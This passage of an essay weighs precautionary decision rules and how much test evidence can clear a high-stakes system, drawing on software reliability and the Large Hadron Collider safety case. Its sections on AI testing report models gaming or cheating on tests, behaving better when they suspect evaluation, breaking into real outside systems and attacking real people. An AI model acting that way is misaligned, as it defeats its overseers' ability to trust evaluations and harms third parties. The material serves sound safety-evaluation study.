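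The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead restricted the principle to certain cases. His 2006 article began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is absurdly cautious. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a terrible job who is offered a wonderful one in Chicago but must fly there to take it. Under maximin, he should stay in New York because the plane might crash.

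Gardiner argued that maximin is reasonable under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes most of the stories that Manson's objection relies on. Gardiner's principle does not require the New Yorker to stay home, because the man knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the new job.

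These conditions would often not hold for an AI developer either. A developer that expects its model to help cure diseases cares about the gains from release, and withholding the model may also have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner's principle therefore avoids blanket prohibition largely because it does not apply to many of the disputed cases. Applying it also requires deciding which threats are realistic, which is hard without at least a rough judgement of probability.

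Bartha and DesRoches took a third approach in 2021, with a lexical model that Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne describe in detail. The model gives every outcome two numbers: −1 for a catastrophe or 0 otherwise, and the outcome's ordinary value. The decision-maker averages each number over the possible outcomes, prefers the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and uses average ordinary value only to break ties. If no outcome is catastrophic, this is the same as standard expected utility theory.

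The model meets Sunstein's objection because it always ranks the options. A regulator facing risks on every side should choose the option least likely to end in catastrophe, even if that means going ahead. The model also meets Manson's objection, because it gives an imagined catastrophe no more weight than its probability warrants. Bartha and DesRoches add that the probabilities need not be precise. For example, if release might cause a catastrophe and withholding could not, the developer should withhold, however small the chance.

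That last case shows that the one-in-a-trillion problem remains. The model's results also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, which the decision-maker must choose. In 2016 the former French president Nicolas Sarkozy invoked the precautionary principle to propose detaining several hundred people whom the intelligence services considered dangerous. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne observe that one person may think locking up someone without a conviction is never acceptable, while another may accept it to prevent a terrorist attack. They extend the model so that people can either rank such outcomes strictly or trade them off. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extend it to the question of how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes and more ordinary risks.

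### What changes when the costs are finite

Supporters of new technology have their own "innovation principle", which European industry groups began promoting in 2013. Under its weak form, governments should fully assess how a proposed regulation would affect innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published a much stronger version for AI in 2019, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits.

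Kaivanto finds that the weak precautionary and innovation principles are compatible. On his reading, both require the regulator to count the costs of wrongly allowing a technology and of wrongly blocking it. The strong versions conflict because each protects something its supporters refuse to trade for anything else, and Kaivanto notes that such values violate the continuity axiom. Nobody can calculate a compromise between strict precaution, which treats a miss as infinitely costly and sets the threshold at zero, and the strictest innovation principle, which treats a false alarm as infinitely costly and sets the threshold at 100%.

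When costs are finite, a danger caused by the precaution itself no longer leads to paralysis. Kaivanto adds that danger to the cost of halting, whether the halt is right or wrong. In the developer's original table, K was 99. If withholding the model also did 100 units of harm in either case, the cost of a miss would fall from 9,900 to 9,800 and the cost of a false alarm would rise from 100 to 200. K would drop to 49, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 2%.

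Even a finite cost can justify acting without waiting for more evidence. Kaivanto, who also uses a pair of bell curves, considers a ban justified without further evidence once almost no result could change the decision. In one illustration, he sets that point roughly where the best policy halts 99.6% of harmless activities. With the earlier warning score and a 1% prior, the developer would reach it at a K of about 150,000.

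A much smaller K is enough for a total ban if people do not trust the tests. Kaivanto shows that when evidence cannot distinguish safe from dangerous technologies, even a slight imbalance in expected costs leads to a total ban or to no restrictions. Someone who starts with even odds of danger will want a ban if K is 1.1 and no restrictions if K is 0.9. He suggests that distrust of science could polarise the debate over AI in this way, even among people who accept that the costs are finite.

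Kaivanto's approach still requires someone to estimate those costs, and he doubts anyone can do so for general-purpose AI models, because they have too many possible uses to list. This is a serious difficulty for a regulator who wants an exact K, but less of one for a regulator who only needs to know whether K is above or below the break-even ratio.

### Infinite stakes or merely large ones?

Infinite stakes explain only part of the fear of blanket prohibition, and probably the smaller part. Treating extinction as an infinite loss leaves the rule unable to choose whenever every option carries some risk of it. Lexical priority does produce a prohibition that no test result and no finite benefit could lift, provided that halting is the option least likely to end in catastrophe. But a decision-maker can avoid that prohibition by accepting that some chance of catastrophe is small enough to be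 worth taking for a large enough benefit. (An expected loss can also be infinite when every single outcome is finite, if the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes shrink too slowly, but that is a different problem.)

The problems caused by large finite losses are harder to avoid than those caused by infinite ones. In the pass/fail test, even modest values of K can produce a blanket prohibition. A better test or a larger benefit from release could lift that prohibition, but the strength of evidence the developer needs grows in proportion to K, and rejecting infinite losses doesn't make that evidence easier to obtain.

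## How much evidence would clear a system when the stakes are extreme?

If missing a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse, clearing the system requires evidence a thousand times stronger, but not always a thousand times as many tests. Depending on the kind of evidence, the developer may need only a few more observations or may have to test for longer than recorded history.

### Independent evidence multiplies

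In the earlier warning-score example, the mean score is 0 for safe models and 2 for dangerous ones, and the prior probability of danger is 1%. At a K of one million, only about one safe model in 6,500 scored low enough on a single test to be released. If the developer can score each model several times, and the errors in those scores are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. A score of 0 is about 7.4 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Two such scores are about 55 times as probable, and five are about 22,000 times.

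The number of scores needed to clear a typical safe model is

n = ½ ln(K/99)

This comes to 4.6 when K is a million, so five scores are enough, and to 11.5 when K is a trillion, so twelve are enough. The number grows with the logarithm of K, so each tenfold rise in K adds only 1.15 scores.

A safe model that gets unlucky scores will need more of them than average. At a K of a million, a developer that takes five scores can release about 57% of safe models. With ten scores, it can release about 96% of them, and only about two in a million dangerous models would get through.

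Repeating the pass/fail test also removes the limit on how far it can lower the odds of danger. A single pass cut those odds by a factor of 18, which was not enough to justify release once K exceeded 1,782. Four independent passes are enough when K is a million, and eight when K is a trillion.

### Testing that finds no failures

Often a developer has no score that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and can only run the model many times to see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose it runs n trials without a failure. Suppose also that it began with no idea of the failure rate, so that every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. The probability that the next trial fails is then

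1/(n + 2)

This result goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If release amounts to one more trial, the developer first needs about K clean trials, or a million when K is a million. If release means a thousand further uses, any of which could go wrong, the developer needs about a thousand times as many.

That starting point is pessimistic, because it puts the chance of failure at 50% before the first trial. For a fairer comparison with the warning score, suppose the developer is 99% sure that the model never fails, and gives the other 1% to the possibility that it fails at some unknown rate, with every rate equally likely. A run of n clean trials then has a likelihood ratio of 1/(n + 1) for a model that can fail against one that never does, and the developer needs about K/99 clean trials to be sure enough that the model never fails.

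| K | Independent warning scores (1% prior) | Clean trials (1% prior) | Clean trials (every failure rate equally likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 10,100 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 10.1 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 12 | 10.1 billion | 1 trillion |

Clean trials are weak evidence because a system that fails once in a million trials will nearly always pass the next one, just as a perfect system will. If the developer knew that every dangerous model fails at least once in 1,000 trials, the evidence from clean trials would multiply, as it does with the scores. About 9,200 clean trials would then be enough at a K of a million, and about 23,000 at a trillion. Without that knowledge, the number needed grows in proportion to K, because the developer cannot rule out ever rarer failures.

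Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been seen. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million.

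The remaining 5% chance of being wrong about the limit matters when K is large. To reduce it to one in a million, a developer has to replace the 3 with about 14. That makes the test between four and five times as long, which is a small increase compared with the extra testing needed to set a lower limit in the first place.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft and reactors. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

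They then ask how long a tester would have to run the software to believe that it meets such a standard. If the tester starts with no view about the failure rate, a run of any length without failure leaves an even chance that the software will run for that long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

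Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because testing tends to reveal the common faults before the rare ones. In one command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times the longer average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Each fix may also introduce a new fault.

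A strong prior would shorten the testing, but it needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has always succeeded. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, Laplace's formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will fall short. Mathematical proof is not enough either, because it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the problem is a "paucity of evidence" and that better statistics will not solve it. Even if engineers built software this reliable, they would not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

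Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They found an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a month and testers can feed it ten a second, the wait falls to 16 days.

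Aviation regulators decided that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they asked for good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looked. If the assumed probability of danger can never go below one in 10,000, software alone can never justify going ahead once K passes about 10,000. A plant that needs more safety has to get it from separate protection. Engineers have not solved the problem since. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the later international standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing.

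### When every test shares the same flaw

An AI developer can run huge numbers of copies of a model at once, which gives it an advantage over an aircraft maker in testing. But treating the results as independent evidence assumes that the tests do not all go wrong together.

Software engineers had hoped to avoid long testing by having separate teams write three versions of the same program and using the answer that most versions gave. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tried this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that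 causes one team's version to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

In Butler and Finelli's example, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure, so they would still think it about a thousand times safer than it is.

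Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the pass/fail tests share a blind spot and would pass a dangerous model every time. Otherwise, each test independently catches 95% of dangerous models. For simplicity, we assume that safe models always pass. The table shows the highest K at which an unbroken run of passes can justify release, given a 1% prior.

| Passes in a row | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
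|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 1,664 |
| 2 | 39,600 | 7,936 |
| 3 | 792,000 | 9,779 |
| 5 | 317 million | 9,900 |
| No limit | No limit | 9,900 |

The second pass is worth a good deal, the third much less, and the fourth almost nothing. After that, the developer's remaining doubt is nearly all about the test programme, and another pass from the same programme cannot reduce it. The evidence floor is 0.01, so by the collapse formula no number of passes clears the model once K exceeds 9,900. To release at a K of a million, the developer would need the chance of a shared flaw to be below about one in 10,000. At a trillion it would need one in ten billion, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that much confidence in any set of tests. (A mistake in a written argument for safety can set a floor in the same way.)

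Milder dependence also limits how much repetition helps. If the errors in the warning scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of scores provides, on average, no more evidence than five independent ones. That is enough to clear a system when K is one million, but not when K is much above two million.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how misleading a large number of trials can be. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It found four, all from tests built by one outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet while their instructions described a simulation. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three because it overlooked a set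 of transcripts in which the models also had internet access.

If the 481 million transcripts were independent trials, the rule of three would put the rate of any kind of incident that never appeared below about six in a billion. But every incident Anthropic found came from the same faulty set-up, so the transcripts probably provide much less evidence than that many independent trials would. They also provide little evidence about situations that none of the tests created.

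### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for one. A model can give different answers to the same request, so one that refuses a request for dangerous instructions may still have a small chance of answering it next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each request, which is more informative than a yes or no, much as an exact warning score is more useful to a developer than a pass.

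They then look only at the ten requests with the highest chances. After a suitable transformation, these chances fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against how rare such requests are. They extend the line to rarer requests that the test was too small to include. A developer could use 1,000 requests this way to predict the worst of 100,000.

The method was tested on attempts to get instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances from several Claude models. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes tested, the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they can lead to a missed catastrophe.

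The forecasts reach up to a thousand times beyond the sample, which could greatly reduce the testing a developer has to do. But a developer facing a K of a billion would still have to extrapolate far beyond the range researchers have checked. The method also assumes that requests in the test come from the same source as requests after release. If users think of attacks that the testers did not, the forecast describes the wrong population, which is another shared flaw.

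Researchers can also make the rare behaviour common on purpose. In importance sampling, they alter a model so that it misbehaves often, collect examples, and then correct for how much more likely the alteration made each one. The estimate is reliable only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods meet this condition. They generated a billion short responses from a small language model and picked out behaviours, such as swearing, that occurred at rates from one in ten to one in 100,000. No method produced representative examples with little effort. Writing a prompt that encourages the behaviour took little effort, but the examples were unrepresentative. Training the model on real examples worked better, but the researchers first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which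 is the work they wanted to avoid.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes calculating the chance of a catastrophic output by analysing the model's internal workings, without using examples. One version of the method represents the possible values in the network's first layer with a bell curve, estimates roughly how the next layer would change that curve, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. In the centre's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in 10^40, which is far too small to confirm by sampling.

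That multiplication assumes the features are independent, as engineers once assumed about separately written programs. If the 20 features always occur together, the true probability is one in 100. The centre acknowledges this problem and gives an example in which two layers do the same calculation and a third step checks whether the results match. They always match, but a method that treats the layers separately puts the chance of a match at 50%. When the centre published the proposal, it had not yet beaten importance sampling in its experiments.

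The centre's immediate aim is a rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe, rather than a precise tiny probability. It argues that this might be enough to distinguish a model that deliberately seeks to do harm from a harmless one, because the harmful model would have a much higher chance of catastrophe. Such an estimate could be especially valuable to a developer at a high K, because it might not miss the same things as tests that only observe behaviour. It could still miss a model that is waiting for a situation the testers know nothing about.

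### When a model suspects a test

Testers have particular reason to worry about one shared flaw, which is that models often recognise that they are in a test and speculate about its purpose (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

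A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass every test, so more tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 1%, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing every test this way. No number of passes could then justify release if a missed catastrophe were more than 990 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to 198 times. These probabilities are invented, and a model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

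The evidence on whether models change their behaviour when tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a false description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. For ordinary models, a test may well make behaviour look worse than it is. But at a high K the decision depends on how a rare dangerous model would behave, and an average over six models is little evidence of that.

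Other results point the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that invites cheating, but in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous. Without that estimate, a developer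 can't say how much evidence of safety a passed test provides.

Other kinds of evidence can help if they don't depend on the same tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that recognises a fixed test may have less reason to suspect one during real work. However, the developer can collect evidence from real work on a large scale only after people have started using the model, which would be too late for a catastrophe that could happen on first use. Monitoring may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

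A failed test loses much less of its value as evidence when some models recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. The arithmetic supports this recommendation. If half of all dangerous models would spot the original pass/fail test and behave well in it, the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 0.06 to 0.58, so a pass is hardly reassuring. The ratio for a fail drops from 9.5 to 4.75, which would still raise a 1% probability of danger to nearly 5%.

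## How did physicists argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe?

For particle colliders, the gap between the harm of a missed catastrophe and the harm of a false alarm is about as large as anyone can imagine. Since 1999, critics have warned that one of these machines, which smash fast-moving particles together, might destroy the Earth. Physicists could not safely test this, so they used evidence from space, where similar collisions have been happening for billions of years. They made this argument first for a collider in the United States and then for the Large Hadron Collider, a much larger machine that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built near Geneva.

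### The fears at Brookhaven

The American machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which collides gold nuclei. In 1999, as it neared completion, the physicist Frank Wilczek publicly called one kind of disaster there "not plausible". The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that the remark brought a surge of questions from the press. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers, and they finished by the end of September.

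*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three fears. The first was that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A black hole is an object with gravity so strong that nothing can escape it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated that gravity in these collisions would be far too weak, at about 10^-22 of the strength of the nuclear force.

The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

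The third fear, which the panel studied most closely, was a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and might convert them into more strange matter until nothing else was left. A positive strangelet would repel them and do no harm. Jaffe and his colleagues thought a disaster would require large strangelets to be stable, small ones to last long enough, the stable kind to be negative, and the collider to be able to make one. They considered each condition unlikely.

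They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space and collide with planets, stars and one another. In 1983 Hut and Rees had estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Brookhaven planned about 2 × 10^11. Jaffe and colleagues divided the second number by the first and put the chance that Brookhaven's collider would cause vacuum decay below 2 × 10^-36.

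To assess the risk from strangelets, physicists looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron in its surface about 10^28 times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator without destroying it. However, a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before doing any damage, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest.

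Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, instead considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would drift slowly into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few explosions for this to be happening. But the argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star. They conceded that someone can always invent a hypothesis to escape such arguments, and claimed only that the collider was safe beyond reasonable doubt. The Brookhaven panel was less troubled by the loopholes because it relied mainly on theory.

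### Why CERN had to keep revising its case

Theory proved less dependable for black holes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one, but in 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was already building, might do so if space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed (Johnson 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*).

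In 2003, a safety study commissioned by CERN found "no basis for any conceivable threat" (*CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears*, Physics World, 2008). For black holes, the study relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which, according to Stephen Hawking, they lose energy and evaporate. No experiment had ever detected this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether the theory was secure.

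CERN then set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group, which reported in June 2008. The group still expected black holes to evaporate, but it also offered an argument that would hold if they did not.

### Counting nature's collisions

The LHC was designed to collide two beams of protons head-on, with each proton carrying 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) of energy. A cosmic ray needs far more energy, about 10^17 electronvolts, to produce an equally violent collision with a stationary proton. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated how often such cosmic-ray collisions have happened.

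About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays with at least that much energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, so about 250,000 strike the planet each second. Over 4.5 billion years, more than 3 × 10^22 have struck it. The LHC's two main detectors were each due to record about 10^17 collisions over the life of the project. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

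The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays hitting it have already produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC experimental programmes. Our galaxy has about 10^11 stars, and the visible universe has about 10^11 similar galaxies, which brings the total to about 10^31 programmes. Cosmic rays add the equivalent of another 3 × 10^13 every second.

No tester could run this many trials. By Laplace's formula, n clean trials can justify going ahead at a cost ratio, K, of up to about n. The Earth's record would be enough for a K of 100,000, the Sun's for a billion, and the visible universe's for 10^31. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to record its destruction. These calculations also assume that each natural collision is a fair trial of the LHC.

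### Fast black holes and slow ones

The count of cosmic-ray collisions applies directly to some dangers, such as vacuum decay, because the bubble of lower-energy space it creates would spread wherever in the universe it formed and however fast it was moving at the time.

Black holes made by the LHC could move much more slowly than those made by cosmic rays. The LHC's two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a collision can leave a heavy particle almost at rest, and the Earth's gravity will hold anything slower than about 11 km per second. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving with the cosmic ray's momentum. A black hole made this way would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. If it had no electric charge, it would interact with matter only through gravity and would hit roughly one particle on the way through.

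The Earth's survival might therefore provide no evidence about a slow black hole that stayed inside the planet and grew. Repeated tests of an AI model were limited by the same kind of shared flaw. If every natural trial differs from the LHC in the same important way, 100,000 trials provide no more assurance than one.

### Three layers of protection

CERN's group relied on a long paper by two physicists to close this gap. One of them, Steven Giddings, had helped show in 2001 that the LHC might make black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave three reasons for thinking any such black holes would be harmless.

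**Black holes should decay.** Even without Hawking's calculation, quantum mechanics implies that a heavy object will break up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano expected such a black hole to last roughly 10^-27 seconds.

**A stable black hole should stay charged.** Most of these black holes would form from quarks, which carry electric charge, so most would start out charged. Physicists understand well how matter slows charged particles. The Earth would stop a black hole with one unit of charge if its mass was below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV, while the LHC could not make one above 14 TeV. If stable charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth or the Sun.

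This argument might fail for a black hole that lost its charge. But the process that would remove the charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, the black hole might not evaporate, but it would probably keep its charge and stop. A mistake in the argument about evaporation would therefore probably strengthen the argument about charge, whereas the usual worry about several layers of protection is that one mistake could defeat them all.

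Giddings and Mangano nevertheless supposed that black holes might be both stable and neutral. They looked for objects dense enough to stop such black holes and found white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a body about the size of the Earth. If the black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars.

In theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and becomes normal beyond some crossover distance. The longer that distance, the faster a black hole can grow. If the crossover distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do serious damage. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can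 see and know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies to every possible distance. In the most extreme case, with a single extra dimension, no white dwarf of about the Sun's mass could have survived for more than a few thousand years.

When Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the assumption least favourable to their conclusion. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also assumed that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence that they are not, because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among many particles and so makes fewer black holes.

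This last layer depends on far fewer objects than the figure of 10^31 suggests. Many white dwarfs have magnetic fields that make cosmic rays lose energy before they land. Johnson reports in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. Neutron stars, which are denser still, offered a second check, but they would not rule out dangerous black holes if cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei and if high-energy neutrinos, another kind of particle from space, were also either missing or unusually unreactive.

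For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use results from Brookhaven's collider, which had by then run for several years. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would melt at that temperature, and they compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Brookhaven's data also supported the Moon argument's assumptions about how fast strangelets would move. Ellis and colleagues added that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial check that it behaved like the same kind of furnace.

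### Who checked the physicists?

CERN's governing council asked its Scientific Policy Committee for a second opinion, and the committee appointed five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed the conclusions. The committee valued the new paper for replacing plausible theory with observations of cosmic rays and stars. It also noted that the white dwarf argument would need further work for future colliders of much higher energy.

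The reviewers were close to the project. Four of the safety group's five members worked at CERN, including Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written the paper the group relied on. Giddings already had an approved visit to CERN coming up. John Ellis, another member of the group, later told a magazine that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that people had a right to see the safety arguments demonstrated.

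Johnson also describes how CERN avoided talking about probability. Its chief scientific officer said that officials had instructions to call the chance of disaster zero rather than very small. At a talk Ellis gave in 2008, a colleague praised him for never saying the word "probability", because critics could multiply even a tiny one by the loss of the Earth. The threshold rule is based on the same multiplication. No finite amount of evidence can justify calling the chance zero, and doing so gives outsiders no figure to check.

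### What the courts decided

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC, claiming that it might create a strangelet, a black hole or a dangerous magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole). In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the machine was safe. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, less than 10%, and had no vote at CERN, so American environmental law did not apply. The plaintiffs had also cited Europe's precautionary principle, but the court held that it was not part of American law. A US court dismissed the case again in 2010, adding that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

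A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, wanted her government to press for a limit on the collider's energy until observations had disproved her fears. In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stated something very like the threshold rule: the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If the harm would be apocalyptic, current science and technology must practically rule it out.

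They still rejected her complaint. They said that some uncertainty always remains and that citizens of a technological society have to live with it. No matter how large the disaster, whoever gives the warning must explain coherently how it could happen before the low threshold applies. Otherwise people could stop any research project by inventing a warning about it.

The judges thus avoided a blanket prohibition without setting an upper limit on the loss. They asked for some evidence of a danger before weighing its size, much as Stephen Gardiner limited his precautionary principle to realistic threats. This seems sensible, but it is only as reliable as the science of the day. The judges also said that a warning must not conflict with a field's established knowledge. A warning in 1999 that the LHC could make black holes might have failed that test, although physicists changed their minds two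 years later.

Johnson wants judges to look more closely at the people who make a safety case. They should ask whether those people's careers depend on the answer and whether their community discourages dissent. They should also consider the argument's complexity, since a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias. And they should compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. His example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who trusted experts on the LHC but warned against trusting them on finance.

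These questions can help a judge decide how much to trust an assessment, but they can't show whether it is right. The argument against vacuum decay does very well on Johnson's test of simplicity. The black hole argument does much less well, but it is complicated partly because Giddings and Mangano took their critics' assumptions seriously.

### What running the collider has shown

The LHC's early accidents were ordinary engineering failures. In 2007 a magnet failed in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and nobody had caught the error in four engineering reviews. In 2008, soon after the launch, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tonnes of helium. The collider later ran at up to 8 TeV, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. It restarted at 13 TeV in 2015.

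For some of the feared events, the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the survival of stars. Giddings and Mangano calculated that if there were two extra dimensions, a trapped black hole might need tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, even if it grew as fast as possible. Running the collider safely for a few years could not rule out such a black hole. White dwarfs have been exposed to the same danger for more than a billion years.

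### Does advanced AI have a comparable record?

The physicists' case was strong because cosmic rays had already caused many similar collisions, often at higher energies than the LHC could reach, and astronomers could see that the stars and planets they struck had survived. The main difference was that anything a cosmic ray created could be moving fast enough to pass through Earth, while something created in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop the fast-moving products too.

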